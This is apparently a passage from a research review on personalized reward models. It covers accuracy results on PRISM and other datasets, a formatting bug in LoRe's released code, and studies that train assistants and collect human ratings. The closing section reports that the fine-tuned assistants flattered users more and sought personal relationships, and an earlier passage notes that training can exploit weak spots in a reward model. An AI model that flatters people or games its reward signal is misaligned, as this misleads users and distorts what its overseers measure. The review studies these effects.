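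Cai and colleagues also report 65.3% on PRISM for a version that uses features from a newer Skywork model. The pooled model used the older features, so the 0.5-point difference is the fairer estimate of what personalization added.

Their method also gives extra weight in training to people it predicts badly. This raised accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM users by less than a percentage point, to about 38%. That figure is low partly by chance, because the researchers used the same test choices to pick out the worst tenth and to measure accuracy for them.

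Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on the three datasets described earlier. The best method was up to 6% more accurate than separate reward models for each person. That figure does not measure an advantage over a pooled model. On the Reddit summaries, the only dataset with human choices, all the methods performed about equally well except a small LLM prompted with the user's most relevant past choices, which did little better than guessing.

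Dong and colleagues explain such results by the "room for personalization", the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of people's own choices. If people are at most 90% consistent, as Dong and colleagues think likely, knowing the individual Reddit annotator could add only 3 to 9 percentage points to the majority vote's 81–87% accuracy. Fitting a model to one person also lowered its scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20% with the simulated datasets, though scores stayed about the same with the Reddit data.

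### The formatting error in LoRe's code

LoRe originally seemed to have a much larger advantage. Bose and colleagues reported that it reached 71.0% accuracy on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model. For new users, LoRe reached 71.0% and the pooled model 61.0%.

Eldagla and colleagues later found an error in the code released with LoRe. The code stored the chosen reply as ordinary text but the rejected reply as a list, so the reward model received the rejected reply with the list's brackets, quotation marks and commas. A model could therefore identify the chosen reply by its lack of brackets, without learning anything about what people like.

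The test data contained the same clue, so holding out comparisons did not expose the problem. The released code gave an accuracy of about 98%, but this fell to about 59%, no better than the ready-made reward model, when Eldagla and colleagues formatted both replies the same way.

They corrected a second mistake. The code was meant to keep LoRe's components close to the ready-made model's scoring direction, but it had loaded numbers from an unrelated internal layer. This also made the code's "ready-made" baseline meaningless.

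The published figure was 71.0%, not 98%, so the released code does not exactly reproduce the original experiment. LoRe's developers told Eldagla and colleagues that the formatting problem had affected their published accuracies, but how much it changed each figure is unclear.

The brackets marked the rejected reply for every user, so a pooled model trained on the same files could have used them just as well. The error inflates accuracy without necessarily favoring personalization. But if researchers run a personalized model on the faulty files and a pooled model on clean ones, they can mistake accuracy gained from the brackets for knowledge of the user. Anyone who has reused LoRe's code should check both files and rerun the comparison.

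Cai and colleagues followed LoRe's experimental setup, but their results show no signs of this problem. LoRe scored 63.0% on PRISM in their tests, far from 98%, and their pooled model did better. They also found a smaller advantage for LoRe over a pooled model on Reddit summaries, about half a point compared with the 2.8 to 5.6 points Bose and colleagues had reported. Most of the change came from the pooled model, whose accuracy was 60–64% in Bose's study and about 68% in Cai's. A poorly fitted baseline can make personalization look useful even when the data are clean.

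### Separating shared tastes from personal ones

Reward Basis Decomposition allows a closer comparison, because removing each user's personal correction leaves a pooled model with the same features and training data.

Eldagla and colleagues fitted the full model to 1,029 PRISM participants and 200 people from Community Alignment. The Community Alignment users had a median of 225 pairs each, from about 75 choices. The researchers kept all pairs from the same conversation turn together, so no replies from a test turn appeared in training.

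| Scorer | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made reward model | 59.0% | 63.6% |
| Shared direction learned from users | 63.3% | 70.5% |

The shared direction is the model's scoring rule without any personal corrections. The table comes from one split of the data, and 70.5% seems to be a favorable result. Over five repetitions, the gain on Community Alignment averaged only about 3 points.

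The personal corrections added nothing to this. On Community Alignment, including them changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points between fits. That spread reflects the different fits and doesn't show how much the result might vary with another sample of users, but several other checks gave the same answer:

- Removing the penalty that keeps personal corrections small changed their contribution to −0.12 points, still indistinguishable from zero.
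- The corrections did not help the 141 users with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250.
- On both datasets, a scoring direction fitted to the user was no more accurate than one fitted to a randomly chosen other person.

New users did no better. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared part to 140 people, then learned a personal correction for each of 60 others:

| Pairs from each new user | Shared direction only | With personal correction | Difference (points) |
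|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 |

With five pairs, the correction mostly fits noise. More pairs reduce the damage, but accuracy never rises above that of the shared direction.

#### Could the method have found personal tastes?

The researchers tested whether the method could detect personal preferences by planting some, first in the 60 simulated users described earlier. One shared direction predicted 52.2% of these users' choices, and a personal direction predicted 91.1%.

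In another test, the features of real PRISM replies were altered so that two groups of users had opposite preferences along one direction, with about 15 pairs per user. A separate direction for each user predicted 87.7% of choices, compared with 57.3% for one shared direction. On the unaltered replies, personal directions predicted only 54.2%, less than a shared direction did. PRISM therefore has enough data to reveal a strong and simple personal preference.

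However, the planted preference was very strong. Each pair's features differ along 4,096 dimensions, so the typical difference along a randomly chosen direction is 1/√4096, or 1/64, of the total difference. The weakest planted signal was half the size of a typical total difference, or about 32 times the typical difference along a random direction. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't show whether the method would find subtler preferences, or ones that don't lie along a single direction.

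#### What the shared direction learned

The shared direction captured something common to many people in a dataset. When the researchers split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves, the direction learned from the first half predicted the second half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the direction learned from the second half itself.

But the tastes it captured did not carry over to Community Alignment, where the direction learned from PRISM was only 59.8% accurate, below the ready-made model. The participants, prompts and replies all differ between the two datasets, so any of them could be the reason. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues similarly mention that Reddit users tend to like informal replies, while PRISM participants tend not to.

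### Why the gains are small

If personalization fails mainly because each person supplies too few choices, it should help more when people supply more. SynthesizeMe's results on Arena fit this explanation. So do LoRe's results in Cai and colleagues' comparison, where it was 1.4 points behind the pooled model on PRISM but half a point ahead on Reddit summaries, which had far more choices from each person. A shortage of choices probably explains some of the failures on PRISM. It is a poor explanation for Community Alignment, where a method that had to learn only a few weights per person showed no benefit even for people with 200 or more pairs.

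**Label noise.** Noise lowers the best possible accuracy, but it shouldn't remove a real advantage completely. Suppose people report their true preference 85% of the time. A model that predicts true preferences with accuracy *a* will match this share of recorded choices:

0.85a + 0.15(1 − a) = 0.15 + 0.7a

A 5-point advantage in predicting true preferences would therefore appear as 3.5 points. Noise in the training choices would reduce the advantage further by making each person's tastes harder to learn. If noise is the main obstacle, personalization should help most on comparisons where people reliably make the same choice again.

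Someone who writes a long, technical question may also like long, technical answers, and a pooled model can adapt to that preference from the question alone. Personal information should therefore help more when people judge prompts they did not write. Personalized methods did slightly better on the choices of the Reddit annotators, who judged other people's posts, than on PRISM, where people wrote their own prompts. But the Reddit annotators also supplied more choices, which could also explain the difference. Community Alignment allows a more direct test because it contains both ready-made prompts and ones the annotators wrote.

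Reward Basis Decomposition can learn only preferences that its features express as a weighted sum. Those features come from a reward model trained on pooled labels, and Barreto and colleagues showed in simulations that such training can lose the properties users disagree about. The planted preferences do not test for this loss, because the researchers put them directly into the features. If these features limit the method, models that read the user's full history and the full replies should gain more. P-GenRM did, but fine-tuned reward models with SynthesizeMe did not.

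A fixed set of weights would also miss tastes that change with the question. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) gives examples of the same person preferring a neutral summary for one prompt and a detailed story for another. Its method finds the user's past prompt most similar to the new one and reuses the three style attributes, such as "concise" or "formal", that best explained that earlier choice. It correctly predicted 66–67% of choices on PRISM with three language models, compared with 55–59% when the researchers put the user's history in the prompt instead.

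This is weak evidence that changing tastes explain the small gains. Yu and colleagues had no pooled baseline, and they tested only three draws of 10 users each. With about 20 pairs per user and a fifth of them used for testing, that is roughly 120 test comparisons in total, so the margin of error is more than 8 points. The reported standard deviations between draws are below 1 point, although chance alone should produce about 7, so they don't reliably measure the uncertainty. The researchers also split pairs into training and test sets at random. PRISM participants often compared several replies to one prompt, so the "most similar past prompt" could be the test prompt itself.

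The gains from personalization may be small because most people in these datasets want much the same things from an assistant, and what looks like disagreement is largely noise. In that case, the gains should stay small even with better models and many more choices per person. The Reddit annotators, who mostly agreed with the majority, fit this explanation well. But replacing a user's own history with other people's made P-GenRM's predictions much worse, which is evidence against all the disagreement being noise. If personal differences are modest and simple features capture them badly, that would fit both P-GenRM's gains and the lack of gains from Reward Basis Decomposition.

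A small average gain could still matter a great deal to a few people. If personalization raised accuracy from 40% to 60% for one user in fifty and changed nothing for the rest, average accuracy would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. Most of the experiments described here could not reliably distinguish a gain that small from zero.

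## Does higher measured accuracy lead to answers that users prefer?

Higher accuracy leads to answers that users prefer in the simplest use of a reward model, where an assistant writes two replies to each request and sends the one that the model scores higher. If the model was tested on the same kind of people and replies, its pairwise accuracy is how often users get the reply they would have picked. Raising accuracy from 64% to 65% gives users the reply they prefer one more time in a hundred. But developers also use reward models to train assistants, where the connection is less direct, and some of the highest published accuracies come from tests in which no user chose anything.

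### Benchmarks with constructed users

*Personalized RewardBench* contains 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and with a rubric listing what that user needed from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a "chosen" reply that followed the rubric and a "rejected" reply that avoided it. Human annotators rated how well the replies met the rubric on a scale from 1 to 5. The chosen replies averaged 4.8 to 4.9, and the rejected ones averaged 1.4 to 1.5.

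The most accurate scorer, again Gemini 3 Flash, picked the reply the user had chosen 72.4% to 75.9% of the time, depending on the subject. According to the benchmark paper, even the best models struggle with personalization. But the scorers in this test had only the question and the two replies, so they could not learn what the individual user wanted.

They still beat guessing because many rubrics list things that most people would like in a reply. For example, one user had a problem at work, and the rubric included advice on talking to a supervisor. The rejected replies were also a little worse in general, with average helpfulness ratings of 4.3 to 4.6, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. Simple classifiers trained on some of the pairs could tell chosen from rejected replies 61% to 65% of the time using only stylistic features such as sentence length and the frequency of common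 words.

When Gemini also received the rubric, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. The hard part is therefore working out what the user wants. Adding a raw profile of the user's past questions to the input made ordinary reward models less accurate, although the profile should help show what the user wants. When another model first predicted the rubric from the profile, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the level reached without a profile.

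In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a reward model that scores two texts by how well each matches the style of a writing sample. The matching text is either another piece by the sample's author or the sample itself with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The other text comes from a different author or from an LLM, which sometimes imitates the sample's author. The larger version of the model was 93.8% accurate on news articles and 94.6% on a collection of personal writing such as emails and essays.

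The 334 test pairs came from only five authors, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 94.3% on both collections without special training. Recognizing how someone writes is also different from knowing what they like to read, since a person who sends blunt emails may still want patient explanations.

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, used reward models as stand-in users. They collected eight replies to each of 10,402 prompts and had ten reward models score every reply. Each simulated user's score is a weighted sum of the ten:

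r_u(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀r₁₀(x, y)

The researchers draw each user's weights at random, so they can create as many users as they like. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. One setting controls how much the users differ. At one extreme, almost all of each user's weight falls on one of the ten reward models, and at the other, every user weights all ten about equally.

These simulated users' choices vary more than a reward model's choices do when researchers prompt it with different personas. The most popular reply won a majority of the simulated users' votes on only about half of the prompts, compared with almost 90% for the personas. But the formula gives some methods an advantage. LoRe represents each user as the formula does, by non-negative weights that add up to 1, so its main assumption is true here by construction. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their users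 closely resemble real people. They call human evaluation a gold standard that is impractical to repeat throughout a method's development.

### Why these preferences are easier to predict

Constructed users don't contradict themselves. If they reported their true preferences only 85% of the time, as in the earlier example of label noise, Gemini's measured accuracy with the rubric would fall from 98% to about 84%, even if it predicted their true preferences just as well.

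Researchers also know the cause of a constructed preference, because they have one reply cover the rubric and the other avoid it. Two ordinary replies, however, differ in many small ways, any of which might explain the user's choice. The rubric or writing sample in a constructed test also contains the information needed to decide, whereas a real user's history may have nothing to do with the current question.

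Researchers still often use simulated users to test whether personalized answers are better. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which steers an assistant towards preferences inferred from a user's conversations, used 40 simulated users based on real people's profiles. An LLM judge that could see the user's profile chose the better answer.

The human judges in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) were three volunteers, who decided which answer better fitted a preference the researchers had described to them. Their majority verdict agreed with the LLM judge on about three quarters of the comparisons. Excluding ties, they favored the new method in 90 of 156 cases, a borderline result that could be due to chance.

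### Training assistants and asking Arena voters

The most direct test of a reward model's usefulness is to train an assistant with it and ask people whether they like the result. Frick and colleagues did this in 2024 with nine of the reward models in PPE. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts, mostly from Chatbot Arena. For each prompt, the reply that a reward model scored highest became the preferred one, and a randomly ranked reply became the rejected one. They then trained a copy of Llama on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones.

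This produced nine assistants that differed only in the reward model used to train them. Over six days in September 2024, Arena visitors cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of these assistants and three Llama models that had not been trained this way.

| Reward model | Accuracy on users' votes in PPE | Arena rating of the trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
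| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| None (the original Llama) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

The best assistant was rated 38 points above the original Llama, so it should win about 55% of comparisons between the two. Each rating has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement.

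Of the measures that Frick and colleagues calculated from users' votes, pairwise accuracy best predicted how much people liked the trained assistant. The correlation between the two columns in the table is 0.71, but with only nine models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Without the two Athene models, the measured correlation falls to 0.28.

How well a reward model ranked existing assistants had almost no relationship with how well the assistant trained with it did. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked existing assistants nearly perfectly, but the assistant trained with it did no better than the original. This makes sense because training requires a reward model to distinguish between replies by the same assistant to the same prompt, not to rank different assistants.

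Among these top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce assistants with lower ratings. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest kinds of prompts predicted these ratings better than its average accuracy did. The researchers suggest that an assistant in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) similarly found that accuracy on the newer RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with how much a reward model improved an assistant. Accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted improvement better. However, the study measured improvement by another reward model's scores rather than people's votes.

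### Can a personalized benchmark predict results?

*Personalized RewardBench* also claims to predict how useful a reward model will be in practice. It tested six ordinary reward models, which had no information about the user, in two ways. In best-of-16 sampling, a small language model wrote 16 replies and the reward model picked one. In the other test, the reward model provided the reward for training the small model by reinforcement learning. An LLM judge then checked how well the answers met each user's rubric.

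The rank correlation between accuracy on the benchmark and answer quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for training. For the two parts of PersonalRewardBench, the earlier benchmark that Ryan and colleagues drew from Arena and PRISM, the correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. With only six reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so all these results are compatible with no relationship.

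The least accurate of the six, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, came second in both tests, while the second most accurate came fifth in one and fourth in the other. The benchmark scored much better on NDCG, another measure of agreement, at 0.92 and 0.93. But two thirds of the possible NDCG score depends on which model comes first, and InternLM2-7B-Reward happened to lead all three rankings. The researchers say the rankings are reliable because they tested each model on about 1,000 questions per subject. More questions make each model's score more precise, but only testing more reward models can show whether the relationship holds generally.

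Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. They argue that training a separate assistant for every user costs too much, so a personalized reward model will have to guide a shared assistant while it writes. At each step, their method combines the assistant's probability for each possible next word with the reward model's score. A reward model that compares finished replies well may score half-written ones poorly.

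The first test was whether the combined score ranked the user's preferred reply above the rejected one. Reward models with higher pairwise accuracy were only slightly more likely to do well on this test. Kendall's tau between the two measures was 0.08 to 0.31 on Reddit summaries and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. The PRISM percentages are consistent with a test of 139 comparisons, which would give each percentage a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance could account for much of the weak agreement between the measures.

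Next, they had assistants write titles for research papers and measured how many words each title shared with the one the author had chosen. These are some of the results for an assistant with 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Reward model's accuracy | Word overlap (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | – | 45.5 |
| Guided by LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Guided by a pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
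| Relevant past examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The 19-point gap in accuracy between the two reward models made no difference to the titles, and showing the assistant some examples worked better than guiding it with either model. The pooled reward model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time. Using the same model to guide an assistant and to evaluate it can therefore greatly exaggerate a tiny improvement.

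The test is weaker evidence about personal taste than it seems. Each rejected title came from another author's paper on a similar topic, so a reward model could often identify the author's title by checking which one fitted the abstract. That would explain how a pooled model reached 85% accuracy without any information about the author. The assistant could already write titles that fitted the abstract, so a reward model's ability to judge fit could do little to improve them. An author may also prefer another title to their own.

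The three studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Frick and colleagues | *Personalized RewardBench* | Rezk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models compared | 9 pooled | 6 pooled | 6 personalized, 3 pooled |
| Use of the reward model | Training | Picking from 16 replies; training | Guiding each word |
| Standard for a good answer | Votes by Arena visitors | Rubric, applied by an LLM | Overlap with the author's title |
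| Correlation between accuracy and answer quality | 0.71 (Pearson) | 0.20 and 0.33 (Kendall) | −0.15 to −0.11 (Kendall) |

The figures for *Personalized RewardBench* are its rank correlations converted to Kendall's tau. They are about the same size as the 0.08 to 0.31 that Rezk and colleagues describe as a failure in their first test, so the two studies report similar figures but reach different conclusions. Neither compares enough reward models to establish whether accuracy matters.

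Better selection among replies may still help users a lot. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports that when an assistant writes several replies, one often suits the user, but that general reward models capture only a small part of the benefit a perfect selector would provide.

### PRISM participants compare four assistants

A few experiments have asked people to judge answers tailored to them. Shenfeld and colleagues used PReF to adapt GPT-4o's answers to real users, and users preferred the adapted answers to GPT-4o's default ones in 67% of comparisons. The comparison did not include answers adapted to users' pooled preferences, so some of the gain may have come from changes that most people would like.

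PRISM-X included both. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, two years after they had first rated replies. The experiment tested assistants, not reward models, because the researchers used DPO to train directly on the PRISM ratings. Each participant compared four versions of Llama without knowing which was which:

- A generic version, as released by Meta.
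- A pooled version, trained further on all participants' ratings.
- A personal version, trained on the same ratings with a code for each participant. Like LoRe, it describes people by their weights on shared components. The resulting code goes in front of the prompt as ten artificial words.
- A prompted version, with instructions containing either the participant's demographics or these plus a summary of their preferences written by GPT-4o.

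Participants held conversations on four themes: anything they liked, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they wrote one opening prompt and picked the best of four replies. They then talked to all four assistants for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription. The last three columns below compare each version with the generic one:

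| Version | Best first reply | Odds of ranking first after the conversation | Rating (0–100) | Weekly bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | 1.7 times | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.6 times | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.8 times | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Fine-tuning on PRISM clearly helped, and it helped just as much with emotional wellbeing, a theme absent from the original data. Most of the benefit came from training on everybody's ratings, as the pooled version did. When a participant's favorite first reply came from either the personal or the generic version, it was the personal one 59% of the time. In the same comparison with the pooled version, it was the personal one only 53% of the time.

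That last difference just missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and the difference in first-place rankings was well within what chance could produce. The personal version was rated significantly higher than the pooled one, but by only 1.5 points out of 100. That lead may be partly due to other differences in how the two versions were trained, rather than to personalization.

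The result fits the prediction studies, including Eldagla and colleagues' finding that a shared scoring direction was as accurate as one with personal corrections. Changing tastes are not an obvious explanation, since 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 descriptions of their ideal assistant still reflected their preferences. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled version may already adapt to people through their prompts.

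The poor results for prompting may not apply to commercial assistants, because the researchers used Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters and did not optimize the instructions. Ratings also depended on the information in the prompt, averaging 59 with a summary of the participant's preferences and 52 with demographics alone.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. These simulated users ranked the four versions in almost the same order as people did, but predicted individuals' choices poorly. Given a participant's actual conversations, GPT-4o identified that person's favorite 40.1% of the time, and this fell to 32.3% when it held its own conversations. Guessing would give 25%, and participants' self-consistency was 68.8%. GPT-4o's rankings also depended heavily on the order in which the assistants were listed. When it held its own conversations,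 it ranked the first assistant best 44.9% of the time and the last only 7.2%.

### What the preferred assistants did differently

Fine-tuning made the replies longer, and participants liked longer replies. Every additional 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. First replies averaged 355 characters for the two fine-tuned versions, 306 for the generic one and 262 for the prompted one. If length were all that mattered, the odds of choosing each version instead of the generic one would be:

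Fine-tuned: 1.57^0.49 = 1.25

Prompted: 1.57^−0.44 = 0.82

The actual odds were 1.46 for the personal version, 1.31 for the pooled version and 0.80 for the prompted one. Length could therefore account for nearly all of the prompted version's disadvantage and most of the pooled version's advantage, but only a little over half of the personal version's. The personal version kept a significant lead over the generic one after adjustment for length, which is some evidence that it had learned more than a general preference for long replies. But longer replies can contain more useful content, so the adjustment may remove some real benefits.

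The researchers then had GPT-5.4 rate every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The fine-tuned versions gave more specific answers, but they also flattered people more and acted more like a friend:

| Trait | Increase after fine-tuning | Change in participants' rating per point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | 0.46 | +4.9 | 2.2 |
| Flattery and excessive agreement | 0.50 | +2.3 | 1.1 |
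| Seeking a personal relationship | 0.63 | +1.1 | 0.7 |

If these associations are causal, the largest part of the improvement came from more specific answers, which users have good reason to want. But flattery and friendliness together added almost as much. Participants judged the assistants after a few minutes of conversation, so the experiment could not show whether they would still be glad of their choice months later. Kirk and colleagues cite other research in which flattering assistants made people behave less considerately towards others and repeated contact with friendly ones led to emotional attachment.

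Participants' behavior often didn't match their stated preferences. They wrote first, or wrote most, to the assistant they said they preferred in only about 30% to 39% of cases. Participants also rated flattery higher, so a reward model that predicted every rating in this experiment perfectly would still give flattery higher scores.
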